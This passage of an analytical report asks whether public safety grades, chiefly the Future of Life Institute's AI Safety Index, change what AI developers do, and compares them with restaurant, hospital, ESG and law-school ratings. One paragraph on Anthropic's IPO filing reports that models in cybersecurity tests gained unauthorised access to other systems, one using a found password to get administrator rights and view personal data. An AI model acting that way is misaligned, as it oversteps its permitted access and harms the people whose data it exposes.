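They may also not have known how limited the refusal was. According to the Future of Life Institute, when journalists asked Amodei about Claude's possible role in an American strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he said he did not know how the military had used it. He added that the use did not violate the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision.

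The episode is good evidence that a simple, highly public act of defiance can attract consumers for a few days. It is weak evidence that they would reward a better safety framework, and it doesn't show whether they respond to safety grades, because nobody published new grades that week. The figures also stop in early March and cover only phone apps and websites, so they leave out most of what businesses buy.

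### Public concern

People can worry about AI and still use the chatbot they are used to. Anthropic had the best overall grade in the July 2025 AI Safety Index, but eight months later ChatGPT still had far more mobile users than any rival. Switching apps is also a poor way to act on a fear of catastrophe, because one person's subscription has almost no effect on what developers build.

Voting and political pressure are better ways to act on this kind of concern. In the example of the $10 safeguard, nearly 8 billion people who aren't customers would each gain 12.5 cents at no cost to themselves. They can't withhold a purchase, but they can support a law requiring the safeguard.

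Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that he saw signs of this. Evidence that chatbots can harm children and teenagers had united what he called a "Bernie to Bannon" coalition, from the American left to the populist right. He hopes that a law requiring companies to test whether their models encourage self-harm would make broader testing requirements easier to pass. As a campaigner, Tegmark has reason to be hopeful, but his route to regulating catastrophic risk notably starts with a harm that parents can see.

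### Investors

Anthropic's securities filing gave investors an unusually long account of the dangers. According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, the section on risks has about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing when it went public. Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and conceded that its models' abilities might advance faster than its safety measures. It disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, and then looked at somebody's personal information.

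The State of AI argues that talking about extinction had little downside for Anthropic, since it helped set the company's products apart, but that a prospectus is different because the company is legally liable for what it tells investors. That liability is a good reason to take the disclosed incidents seriously. The length of the warnings is less impressive, because a company is harder to sue over something it has warned investors about. Mowshowitz thought the filing mentioned existential risk only briefly, and that Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing says little about the risks to everyone else, and proposes a second prospectus for the public.

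The warnings did not deter investors. On November 18 Anthropic (2026) announced that it and some existing shareholders would sell 980 million shares at $83 each. The price was above the expected range and valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* reports that the sale raised a record $81.3 billion and that the shares rose on their first day of trading. The company's value had nearly quadrupled from $380 billion in February, over the nine months in which it fought the Pentagon.

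Investors were not necessarily paying for safety. Straight Arrow News' *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue had reached $47 billion, up from $10 billion a year earlier, which is enough to explain much of investors' enthusiasm. When analysts discussed safety, they tended to treat it as a possible cost. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advised investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow releases or limit Anthropic's earnings from its best models. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might value the shares less because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which has to balance shareholders' interests against its mission.

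There is little sign that a bad safety grade makes it hard to raise money. SpaceX, whose finances are tied to xAI's, raised $75 billion in June, when xAI had a D from the Future of Life Institute. A month later xAI got an F. This is only weak evidence, because SpaceX's investors were buying much more than an AI developer. A contract in SpaceX's filing may better illustrate how little the grade matters in business. Augment lists it among Anthropic's commitments, as a reported $1.25 billion a month for computing power from xAI. If that is correct, Anthropic, which has the best grade, is paying one of the worst-graded developers about $15 billion a year.

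Deals of this kind may constrain Anthropic more than its shareholders do. Mowshowitz puts its total commitments for computing power at roughly $800 billion. Some of these agreements require minimum payments regardless of demand, and Mills reports that missing certain obligations could trigger defaults on others. A developer that pauses still has to pay for computers it isn't using, so each new contract makes a long pause more expensive.

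Anthropic has some protection from impatient investors. It had $131 billion on hand before the share sale, and Mowshowitz expects a special class of shares to leave the founders largely in control as long as enough of them stay. New shareholders who dislike a delay can sell, but they can't easily force the company to speed up. Anthropic announced its delay to pretraining twelve days after pricing its shares, so going public has not yet prevented at least a short delay.

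## What public ratings did in other industries

AI safety grades are barely two years old, so there has been little time to study their effects. Restaurants, hospitals, manufacturers and law schools have been publicly graded for much longer. Researchers have found that these grades often change behavior, though not always in the way the graders hoped.

### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of unsanitary restaurant kitchens. A month later the county's supervisors voted unanimously to make restaurants display their hygiene grades, according to the Transparency Policy Project. Inspectors had been scoring kitchens for years, and from January 1998 they issued cards that showed customers the results: an A for 90 to 100 points, a B for 80 to 89, a C for 70 to 79, and the score itself for anything below 70.

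Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, studied inspection and tax records for 13,544 restaurants. The average hygiene score rose from about 75 to 90, but they estimate that about 10 points of the rise came from two changes in the scoring rules, one just before hygiene grade cards were introduced and one just after. They attribute 4.4 points to compulsory cards.

Customers also responded to the cards. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not depend on changes in its hygiene. Once restaurants had to display the cards, revenue rose by 5.7% at those with an A, or nearly $15,000 a year for an average restaurant. It rose by 0.7% at those with a B and fell by 1% at those with a C.

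Inspectors also seem to have become more generous. Scores bunched at exactly 90, probably because inspectors overlooked a violation when a restaurant was a point or two short of an A. Jin and Leslie therefore used a measure that did not depend on inspectors, hospital admissions for illnesses that people usually catch from food. These admissions fell by 13.3% in Los Angeles in 1998 and rose by 3.2% in the rest of California. After further adjustments, they concluded that the cards had reduced such admissions by about 20%.

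This result became famous, and nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide later adopted restaurant grading. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials or commentators cited the fall in illness in 61% of the debates it identified. But it also examined data from a much longer period and found that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had hit Southern California shortly before the cards were introduced. The main source appeared to be a single egg ranch. As the outbreak faded, illness fell throughout the region, including in Orange County, which did not grade restaurants.

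| Salmonella cases per 100,000 people | Los Angeles | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (cards begin in Los Angeles) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Ho and colleagues then applied Jin and Leslie's method to the other Southern California counties, none of which had changed its grading, and found the same apparent effect there. The benefit disappeared when they compared Los Angeles with those counties. In a reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) agreed that the fall in illness was not significant compared with the rest of Southern California, but said it was pronounced compared with the centre and north of the state. They suggested that the cards might also have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties. That is possible, but Ho and colleagues found no significant sign of it, and illness had begun falling before the cards were introduced.

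The cards may still have prevented some illness, but whether they did is unknown. Jin and Leslie counted only 309 to 431 food-related hospital admissions a year in Los Angeles, so one outbreak can hide a real improvement. In one of Ho and colleagues' main comparisons, the estimated effect of compulsory cards is zero, but the margin of error runs from a fall of about 18% to a rise of about 22%. In an earlier version of the paper, they wrote that better research designs could not reliably detect even substantial effects. They did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so the evidence that the cards influenced restaurants and customers is still good.

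### Report cards for heart surgeons

In December 1990 New York began publishing the death rates of heart bypass patients at each hospital, and in 1992 it added figures for individual surgeons. Pennsylvania published its own in November 1992. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, so that a hospital would not look bad just because it took difficult cases. Several studies of New York's figures found that care improved dramatically.

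Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (*Is More Information Better?*, 2003) suspected that some of the improvement came from surgeons choosing easier patients. A surgeon may see that a patient is frailer than the records suggest, but a state can adjust its report cards only for what is in the records. In one survey they cite, 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier patients.

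A surgeon's published record could improve while patients did worse. Suppose 80 healthier patients each have a 2% chance of dying with surgery, and 20 sicker ones each have a 10% chance with surgery and a 20% chance without it. If the surgeon operates on everyone, the expected death rate is 3.6%, or 3.6 deaths. If the surgeon turns away the sicker patients, the published rate falls to 2%, but expected deaths among all 100 patients rise to 5.6. Perfectly adjusting the published rate for how sick patients were would remove the reward for turning them away, but imperfect adjustment might not.

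Dranove and colleagues avoided the problem by studying all elderly heart attack patients in Medicare, the US public insurance programme, whether or not they had surgery. They compared New York and Pennsylvania with other states from 1987 to 1994. After the report cards appeared, bypass patients in the two states were healthier than before relative to those elsewhere, by about 4% to 5% on measures of earlier hospital care. Heart attack patients as a whole showed no such change. The number of bypass operations rose among healthier patients but not among sicker ones.

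The sicker patients did worse. They had more repeat heart attacks, and the share who returned to hospital with heart failure within a year rose by about 2 percentage points, from a base of 9.4%. The evidence on deaths was less clear. The report cards helped match patients with hospitals, since teaching hospitals treated a larger share of severe cases. But Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards did more harm than good in the short run. Hospitals may have improved after 1994, when the data end.

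### Companies rated on pollution and charity

KLD Research & Analytics began rating large American companies around 1990 for investors who wanted to avoid irresponsible ones. Chatterji and Toffel (2010) studied several hundred companies in *How firms respond to being rated*, using KLD's decision to rate many more companies than before. Companies with poor environmental ratings later improved more than other companies. The improvement came mainly from those that could improve cheaply and those in heavily regulated industries, which had more to gain from a better reputation.

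A rating can also affect companies it leaves out. Sharkey and Bromley (2015) found that unrated companies reduced their toxic emissions as KLD rated more of their peers, perhaps because managers expected to be rated too. This happened only in highly regulated industries. If the same is true of AI, the Future of Life Institute's Index might influence Amazon, Microsoft and NVIDIA even though it doesn't grade them.

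KLD's criticisms were more informative than its praise. It listed environmental "concerns" and "strengths" for each company, and Chatterji, Levine and Toffel found that the concerns summarised past pollution fairly well. Companies with more listed concerns also later polluted slightly more and broke more rules. The strengths did not accurately predict pollution or violations. An AI grader might learn more from a company's record of incidents than from its list of good policies, though nobody has tested this.

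Praise from KLD sometimes backfired. It rated a company as generous if it gave at least 1.5% of its pretax profits to charity, and hoped the others would give more. In *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022), Lewis and Carlos report from their own study that the others did not give more, and that companies KLD called generous cut their giving by about a quarter, from above 2% of profits to about 1.5%. They suspect managers feared that shareholders would see the label as a sign of waste, and analysts and large investors did eventually penalise companies with good ratings. The cut also brought giving down to roughly KLD's threshold, so some companies may have been giving only enough to keep the label.

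### Crash tests and law school rankings

Car manufacturers change their designs in response to crash tests, but sometimes only the parts that are tested. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, introduced a test in which the front corner on the driver's side hits a barrier at 40 miles per hour. Many models did badly, and manufacturers strengthened them, which protected drivers better. In 2016 the Institute ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had earned its top grade on the driver's side, and only one did as well. The Institute began grading the passenger's side the following year.

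Law schools changed more than the things their rankings measured. For *Rating the Rankings*, Espeland and Sauder (2009) interviewed staff about the annual *U.S. News & World Report* rankings, which depend partly on students' test scores, graduates' employment and a survey of reputation. One dean said that almost every decision now began with the question "How will this affect our ranking?" Many schools moved scholarship money from students who needed it to students with high test scores. Careers staff spent less time advising students and more time finding out whether each graduate had a job. Schools also spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on brochures for people who might fill in the survey, although administrators admitted that they rarely read other schools' brochures.

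Other tactics had no educational purpose at all. One college offered new graduates a $5 sandwich voucher for donating $1, which raised the share of alumni who gave. Some schools moved students with low scores into part-time programmes that the rankings didn't count. Espeland and Sauder's interviews are good evidence that staff did these things, but they don't show how common each tactic was or how much students lost. The pressure came partly from false precision, since a tenth of a point on one criterion could change a school's rank. (OpenAI missed a C+ in the latest AI Safety Index by even less.)

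Espeland and Sauder thought it would help to have several competing rankings. Business schools had about half a dozen prominent ones, and could emphasise whichever suited their approach. But disagreement among raters also weakens the pressure to improve. In *Aggregate Confusion* (2022), Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon compared six agencies that rate companies on environmental, social and governance issues, and found an average correlation of 0.54 between two agencies' ratings, where 1 means perfect agreement. More than half of the divergence arose because the agencies measured the same thing in different ways. For example, one might judge a company's treatment of workers by staff turnover and another by lawsuits. A company that gets conflicting ratings may not know what to fix, and can advertise whichever flatters it. AI developers already have some freedom to choose among scorecards in this way.

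### The conditions for success, applied to AI developers

These cases suggest that a public rating is most likely to improve conduct under five conditions:

- The rater can measure the harm, or something closely connected to it.
- People who see a bad grade can easily go elsewhere, and they want what the rating rewards.
- The rater tests often, and companies can't choose what it sees.
- Companies can improve at low cost.
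- The law supports the rating, by requiring disclosure or by threatening companies that do badly.

No study has tested all five together, and these industries differ in many other ways, so the list is only a reasonable guess.

#### Measuring the harm

Catastrophic risk from AI meets this condition least well because there are no catastrophes to count. Waiting for more data would hardly help. Suppose ratings halved the annual chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%. The chance of getting through ten years without one would rise only from about 90% to 95%, so a decade without a catastrophe would be almost no evidence that the ratings had worked. Even in Los Angeles, with hundreds of hospital admissions a year to count, researchers could not settle whether the cards had reduced illness.

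Graders can measure ordinary failures, such as how often an agent cheats or how many jailbreaks succeed. Like hygiene scores, these measures are closer to the harm than a written policy is, but nobody knows how closely they track catastrophic risk. Tests of released models are also incomplete, as were New York's early figures, which counted only the patients who had surgery. A developer's public models could become safer while it used more dangerous ones internally.

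#### An audience that can go elsewhere

A diner who sees a C hygiene grade in a restaurant's window can easily eat next door instead, which lowers their own risk of getting sick. Chatbot users can switch just as easily, but choosing a safer developer would mostly protect other people.

Buyers might pay more attention to safety grades that were easier to find. The restaurant card was on display when customers chose where to eat. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes how the review site Yelp tried to do the same online by posting San Francisco's hygiene scores. Customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to those with higher scores. A prominent alert on the pages of the worst restaurants reduced purchase intentions by a further 9%, and made those restaurants less likely to earn a second alert. AI grades mostly appear in long reports that few customers open. An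 app store or a cloud company could show the grades next to the price, and compare sales with and without them.

Publicity would help only if the audience valued safety. KLD praised companies for something their investors regarded as waste, and the Pentagon likewise treated Anthropic's restrictions on military use as a defect. Publicity can make a safeguard harder to keep when an important customer dislikes it.

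#### Frequent tests

Los Angeles inspected each restaurant about twice a year, at random times. The AI Safety Index comes out about as often, but companies control most of what its reviewers see. Buying access to a released model and testing it is closer to a surprise inspection, as long as the model does not recognise the test.

AI developers also replace their models much faster than restaurants replace their kitchens, so a grade may describe a model that customers no longer use.

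Changes in the scoring rules make it even harder to see progress. They accounted for about two thirds of the rise in Los Angeles hygiene scores, and Jin and Leslie could separate their effect from that of the cards only because the rules and the cards changed on different dates. SaferAI and Stanford's transparency index both changed their rules between editions. Graders could solve much of this problem by rescoring the old evidence under the new rules and publishing both results.

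#### Cheap improvements

AI developers meet this condition for some safeguards but not others. Anthropic could let whistleblowers appeal, and OpenAI could promise to test its models on a fixed schedule, without giving up much. Filters would require a larger sacrifice, but competitors have shown that they are practical. If AI developers respond as the polluters Chatterji and Toffel studied did, we would expect ratings to lead to changes like these long before they lead anyone to hold back a valuable model.

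The size of the reward also matters. An A raised a Los Angeles restaurant's revenue by 5.7%, which would pay for a lot of cleaning. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, revenue grows by 5.7% in about two weeks, so a delay that postponed growth by two weeks would cancel out a reward of that size. A company would need a much larger reward to make up for delaying a model by months.

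#### The law

Los Angeles relied on regulation as well as customers. The county could close a restaurant that scored below 60 twice in a row, and most of its cities made the grade cards compulsory within a year. New York and Pennsylvania made reporting on bypass surgery compulsory, so hospitals could not keep bad records private. By contrast, California lets AI developers define their own thresholds, and Illinois won't require outside audits until 2028.

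Businesses may improve merely because they expect a law. In Los Angeles cities where displaying the card was still optional, scores rose by 3.25 points, nearly three quarters of the rise under compulsory display. Jin and Leslie warn against taking this as proof that voluntary disclosure works, because restaurants may have been preparing for display to become compulsory. AI developers may likewise take voluntary ratings more seriously if they expect governments to require similar evidence later, and the ratings could lose much of their effect if that expectation fades.

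## Whether the ratings have changed what AI developers do

The Future of Life Institute has graded the leading AI developers four times, and most improved slightly after their first bad marks. But the Institute also changed how it graded them, and new laws began to require many of the same things. The easiest change to credit to the Institute's AI Safety Index is a small one, that more of the large American companies now answer its survey.

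### Four editions of grades

| | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C (2.13) | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ (1.32) | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ (1.55) | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | F (0.65) | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | D (1.11) | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
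| xAI | D- (0.75) | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | – | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| Mistral | – | – | – | F (0.33) |
| Indicators | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| Reviewers | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |

Six companies appear in every edition. Their average score rose from 1.25 to 1.57 and then 1.74, before slipping to 1.63.

Much of the first rise in scores came from a change in method. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) lowered a company's transparency grade by one step if it did not engage with the survey. In the second edition, the Institute made the survey one indicator among several and rebuilt the transparency domain around other kinds of disclosure, such as the instructions a company gives its chatbot. Anthropic's grade in that domain rose from D+ to A-, which accounts for roughly 0.4 of the 0.51 points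 it gained overall. Google DeepMind's transparency grade rose from D to B, while its average across the other five domains fell.

The graders changed too. Only four reviewers served on all four panels. *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025) reports that SaferAI supplied the marks for safety frameworks in July 2025. The close match between the two scorecards that summer was therefore not independent confirmation of either. The Institute's own reviewers awarded the framework marks in the next two editions.

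Some of the movement looks like noise. Z.ai's marks for risk assessment were D+, F, D+ and F, and the company's testing is unlikely to have improved and worsened that often. DeepSeek gained 0.65 points in December 2025 and lost 0.55 in the next edition. The Institute had begun giving reviewers an explanation of Chinese regulation, which may have helped DeepSeek at first, but reviewers had the same kind of explanation when its score fell. If a company's score can swing by half a point, a gain of 0.2 is weak evidence that its conduct has improved.

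### Who answers the survey

| | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| OpenAI | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Links only | No | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Links only | No | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Links only | No | No | Yes |

"Links only" means that the company just pointed the Institute to material it had already published. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral have never answered.

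No law requires companies to fill in this survey, so the growth in replies is the best evidence that the Index has influenced anyone. Max Tegmark, the Institute's founder, told Axios that the growth "shows that they care". Companies may also have replied because the survey was shorter, since the Institute cut it from 85 questions to 34 after the first edition. Participation has now stopped growing, with five companies replying in each of the last two editions, though Meta replaced xAI in the latest.

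The replies do have some value. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reports that Tegmark counted Google's openness about its whistleblowing policy among the improvements companies had made. Google described the policy in its survey answers, which the Institute then published. The Index clearly prompted that disclosure, but this doesn't mean Google treats whistleblowers any differently.

### What became of the advice

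In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute gave each company examples of how to raise its score with "relatively modest effort". It also asked all of them for a first plan to control the very advanced AI they hope to build. These suggestions are a better test than the grades of whether the ratings change what companies do, because anyone can check whether a company followed them.

| Advice in July 2025 | Company | Position by June 2026 |
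|---|---|---|
| Publish a full whistleblowing policy | Anthropic | Published a partial one in December 2025 |
| | Google DeepMind | Not published, but described in the survey |
| | Meta | Not published; new AI procedures in preparation |
| | xAI | Not published |
| Publish a safety framework | Z.ai | Not published |
| | DeepSeek | Not published |
| Strengthen the draft framework | xAI | Final version in August 2025; reviewers still found its thresholds "effectively non-binding" |
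| Publish a plan for controlling advanced AI | All seven | Reviewers found "no explicit safety strategy" even at the three leaders |

The first three pieces of advice were fairly easy to follow, yet only Anthropic and xAI did much about them. The Institute had even reminded Z.ai of the framework it had promised at the Seoul summit.

Praise doesn't seem to have protected good practices either. The July 2025 edition commended Anthropic for running the only human trials of whether a model helps people to create biological threats, and for not training its models on users' data. The next edition from the Future of Life Institute reported that, by November, Anthropic had started training on users' conversations by default and had left human trials of this kind out of its latest round of risk assessment. It later ran trials on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's mark for current harms, which covers privacy,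 fell from B- to C+. But its mark for risk assessment rose from C+ to B despite the missing trial, and its overall score went up slightly.

### Whistleblowing policies

A rating can easily get credit for something it didn't cause, as OpenAI's whistleblowing policy shows. Hardin's announcement of the July 2025 edition says that OpenAI had overtaken Google DeepMind since the first edition partly by publishing this policy. But OpenAI published it in October 2024, two months before the first edition, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*. The policy followed a public row over agreements that appeared to make staff ask permission before taking concerns to regulators, so press exposure is a much better explanation for it than the rating.

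Anthropic's policy is a harder case because several kinds of pressure arrived within six months.

- **July 17, 2025:** The Institute advised Anthropic to publish its policy.
- **Later in July:** The AI Whistleblower Initiative (2025), a nonprofit, launched a campaign asking leading developers to do the same.
- **September:** California enacted SB 53, which requires large developers to give staff an anonymous internal channel for reporting catastrophic dangers.
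- **October:** Anthropic answered the Institute's survey for the first time. It said that it planned to share more of its policy soon, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025).
- **December:** Anthropic published a policy for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It left other kinds of misconduct to policies that were still private.
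- **January 1, 2026:** SB 53 took effect.

AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) describes Anthropic as the first major AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy without pressure from regulators or a scandal. That seems generous because SB 53 was about to take effect, although the law requires a reporting channel and not a public policy. The European Code of Practice comes closer to requiring publication, because it gives posting the policy on a company's website as an example of how to make it available to staff.

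Anthropic's survey answer is the best evidence that the Index had an effect, because the company told the Institute about its plan before carrying it out. But Anthropic could have made that plan for other reasons. The Index and the campaign also weren't independent, because the AI Whistleblower Initiative had supported the Institute's research on whistleblowing. Together they probably made publication more likely, but the dates can't show how much each contributed.

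OpenAI updated its own policy on January 12, 2026. The Information wrote that OpenAI had "one-upped" Anthropic, and that the update might push other companies to follow. If OpenAI was responding to Anthropic, this was a small race to the top, and the Index may have helped start it. But SB 53 had taken effect less than two weeks earlier, so OpenAI may simply have been complying with the law.

Public pressure can also make a company hostile. The founder of the AI Whistleblower Initiative told Transformer that one developer, which he didn't name, had responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter.

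### Meta's rise to fourth place

Meta came last in the first edition, when it had no safety framework. It published one in February 2025, at the Seoul deadline, and its grade for frameworks rose from F to D+. In December 2025 it still ranked sixth of eight companies, and Kulp noted that it was the only American company that hadn't answered the survey. The Institute advised Meta to answer the survey, test its models more thoroughly, give its safety bodies more authority and be more cautious about releasing model weights.

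By the next edition, Meta had done some of this. It answered the survey, published a more detailed framework and ran more tests on its new model, Muse Spark. It also gave outside evaluators access to versions of the model before release. Its marks rose in four of the six domains, but its mark for current harms fell from D+ to D-.

Meta's move from sixth to fourth makes its improvement look larger than it was. Its score rose by only 0.22, and it would have come fourth even with its old score of 1.10, because xAI and Z.ai both fell below that.

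The Institute's advice may have helped, but Meta was changing for other reasons too. Reviewers noticed a shift in its attitude to the risks of advanced AI after a leadership reshuffle. It also had a new flagship model, Muse Spark, to test and report on, whereas in 2025 it had no model at the frontier. A $375 million jury verdict over children's safety may have made its lawyers more careful, though the case concerned a very different kind of harm.

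The influence of the law is easier to see. Meta told the Future of Life Institute that it was drafting a procedure for staff to report any "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" arising from catastrophic risk. SB 53 uses almost exactly those words, so whoever drafted the procedure was probably working from the statute. The law explains Meta's survey response less well than it explains the company's other changes.

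### xAI's fall to seventh

xAI started out as the most cooperative American company in the Index. It was one of only two companies to answer the first survey properly, and it answered the next two as well. Fear of a bad grade may have had little to do with this. Axios' *AI firms flunk existential risk planning, new report finds* (2025) mentions that xAI's owner, Elon Musk, had signed the Institute's 2023 open letter, so he already had some sympathy with its aims.

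xAI came fourth in both 2025 editions. In August 2025, a month after the Institute advised it to strengthen its draft framework, it published a final version. That looks like a response to the Index, but xAI had also promised a framework at Seoul and was already late. The new version was not clearly stronger, either. SaferAI's score for it was two points lower than for the draft.

The scandal over Grok's sexualised images followed in January 2026. On February 2 SpaceX confirmed that it was buying xAI, in a deal that valued the company at about $250 billion. The Institute sent out its next survey in April, and xAI did not reply. In July xAI's score fell from 1.17 to 0.65.

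Part of xAI's fall probably came from disclosing less. Its grade dropped from D to F for governance and from C to D for information sharing, the two domains that depend most on disclosure. The score ranges for those grades imply that the two domains account for between a third and five sixths of the total fall. But reviewers also found serious problems that a survey reply would not have fixed, including gaps in xAI's tests for dangerous abilities. The Institute still gave xAI some credit for its whistleblowing answers in the previous survey.

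It isn't clear why xAI stopped answering. Its new owner may have had other priorities, or the staff who used to complete the survey may have left. The company may also have decided that answering wasn't worthwhile, since it had answered three times and never received a grade above D. If so, a low grade led a company to disclose less, which is the opposite of the Index's intended effect.

Meta and xAI both had poor grades and operated under the same Californian law, but Meta became more cooperative and xAI became less cooperative. This fits Karnofsky's view that outside pressure works mainly through employees who already take safety seriously. But two companies are too few to establish this, especially since both changed leaders or owners at about the same time.

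### What companies say about their grades

Companies have said little in public about their grades, and there is no clear example of a developer using one in its marketing, perhaps because a grade such as C+ would be hard to advertise.

Mistral, which came last in July 2026, told Axios that the Institute's approach penalises open-source developers. Its customers can download its models and add whatever safety controls they need, and it thinks that letting a few companies decide in private what is safe is itself a risk. The point about controls is a reasonable objection to tests that leave them out, but it doesn't explain why Mistral came last. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek also release open models, and all three scored higher. Releasing a model's weights also doesn't prevent a company from publishing a safety framework or its whistleblowing policy.

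Tegmark told Axios that the survey is "already having an impact in internal discussions". That is plausible, since someone at each company has to collect the answers and may find that the company has no good answer to a question. But Tegmark is promoting his own organisation's work, and outsiders can't see those discussions. A memo or a former employee's account showing that the Index changed a decision would be much better evidence.

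### Ratings and laws at the same time

The European Union's obligations for general-purpose AI models began to apply in August 2025, with enforcement due a year later. SB 53 took effect between the third and fourth editions of the Index, and when Kulp wrote in December 2025, New York was close to passing a similar law, the RAISE Act. Any improvement since the summer of 2025 could therefore be a response to the ratings, the laws, or both.

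The Institute itself links the fuller frameworks that five American companies had published by 2026 to approaching legal deadlines. Its reviewers see the relevant laws alongside the evidence, so a company that complies with SB 53 may get a better grade even if the Index had no influence on what it did.

One way to separate the influence of the ratings from that of the law is to look at what the Institute wants but the law doesn't require. Companies have a poor record on these measures. More of them answer the survey, and Anthropic published part of its whistleblowing policy. But no company has produced a plan for controlling superintelligence that reviewers consider credible, and the Institute found that almost none gets a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations.

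Comparing companies also suggests that a grade from the Institute is neither enough to get a framework written nor necessary for it. The four graded companies from outside the United States still have no published framework, although the Institute has advised each of them to write one. Seven companies that the Institute doesn't grade, including Amazon and Microsoft, do have frameworks. The comparison is rough, because the companies differ in many ways and SaferAI has since graded those seven. The law doesn't explain everything either, since Mistral is based in the European Union and still has no framework.

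The laws haven't had an obvious effect on the highest grades so far. Between December 2025 and July 2026, the scores of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all fell slightly, even though SB 53 had come into force. One reason is that the companies weakened their commitments to pause, which SB 53 did not prohibit.

### Influence through journalists and legislators

A rating that a company ignores may still affect it later by helping to bring about a law. The Future of Life Institute lists coverage of the first edition of its ratings in TIME, Fortune, IEEE Spectrum and other outlets, including a CNBC piece in which Tegmark argued that governments should regulate AI companies. He made the same argument to Kulp a year later, complaining that the United States regulates AI less than sandwich shops. He wants an agency like the Food and Drug Administration that would require companies to convince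 experts a model is safe before selling it.

The two routes, competition between companies and regulation, may depend on different grades. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist on the first panel, hoped the Index would highlight good practices and encourage competitors to adopt them. That is easier if some companies earn good grades, whereas bad grades are more useful to a campaigner for regulation. Tegmark said in July 2025 that the findings "reveal that self-regulation simply isn't working". Outside reviewers choose the grades, so this doesn't mean that the Institute marks companies down on purpose. But a company has less reason to cooperate if it suspects that people will use the grades to argue for regulating it, however well it does.

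Researchers could look for this influence in committee reports, hearings and statements by a bill's sponsors. Ho and colleagues searched debates over restaurant grading in a similar way, but nobody seems to have done so for AI laws. The Index's influence would still be hard to separate from that of the Institute's other work, which since February 2026 has included a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation.

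The Institute has also tried to change how companies lobby. In December 2025 it advised OpenAI and Google DeepMind to lobby less against state laws on AI safety. Seven months later, reviewers still found both companies more hostile to such laws than Anthropic, and said OpenAI had backtracked on Illinois legislation within a month.

### How to test for an effect

No published study appears to have tested whether safety ratings change what AI developers do. Chatterji and Toffel could compare several hundred companies in their study of environmental ratings, but only six developers have been in every edition of the Index.

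A sound study would compare graded practices with similar ungraded ones, at both graded and ungraded companies. Suppose, using invented figures, that over a year the graded companies adopt 20% of the graded practices they had been missing and 10% of the ungraded ones, a difference of 10 points. Some graded practices may have been spreading anyway, perhaps because of a new law, so the researchers also look at companies without grades. If those companies adopt 12% of the same graded practices and 8% of the ungraded ones, a difference of 4 points, the estimated effect of the ratings is 10 − 4 = 6 points. The ungraded companies might also improve because they expect to be graded next, as unrated polluters may have done, which would make the estimate too low.

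Researchers would need to choose the practices and the dates in advance. Otherwise they could look back over two years, notice the few things that improved and credit the ratings for them, as Hardin did with OpenAI's whistleblowing policy. Military work might be a useful case. The Institute had an indicator for it in 2024, dropped it for both 2025 editions and brought it back in 2026. Companies loosened their limits on military work during those years, and a researcher could now check whether restoring the indicator slows that loosening.

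The Institute could also run an experiment. For each company, it could write two recommendations that are equally easy to follow and that no law requires, toss a coin to decide which to publish, and keep the other in a sealed record. A year later it would check which the companies had followed. If each of the nine companies had followed exactly one, and publication made no difference, the chance that at least eight had followed the published one would be 10 in 512, or about 2%. In practice many companies would follow both or neither, so the Institute would need several pairs for each company. It would also have to hold back some good advice for a year, but this would do little harm, since companies have not acted on most of the advice it has published.

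## How a company can look safer without being safer

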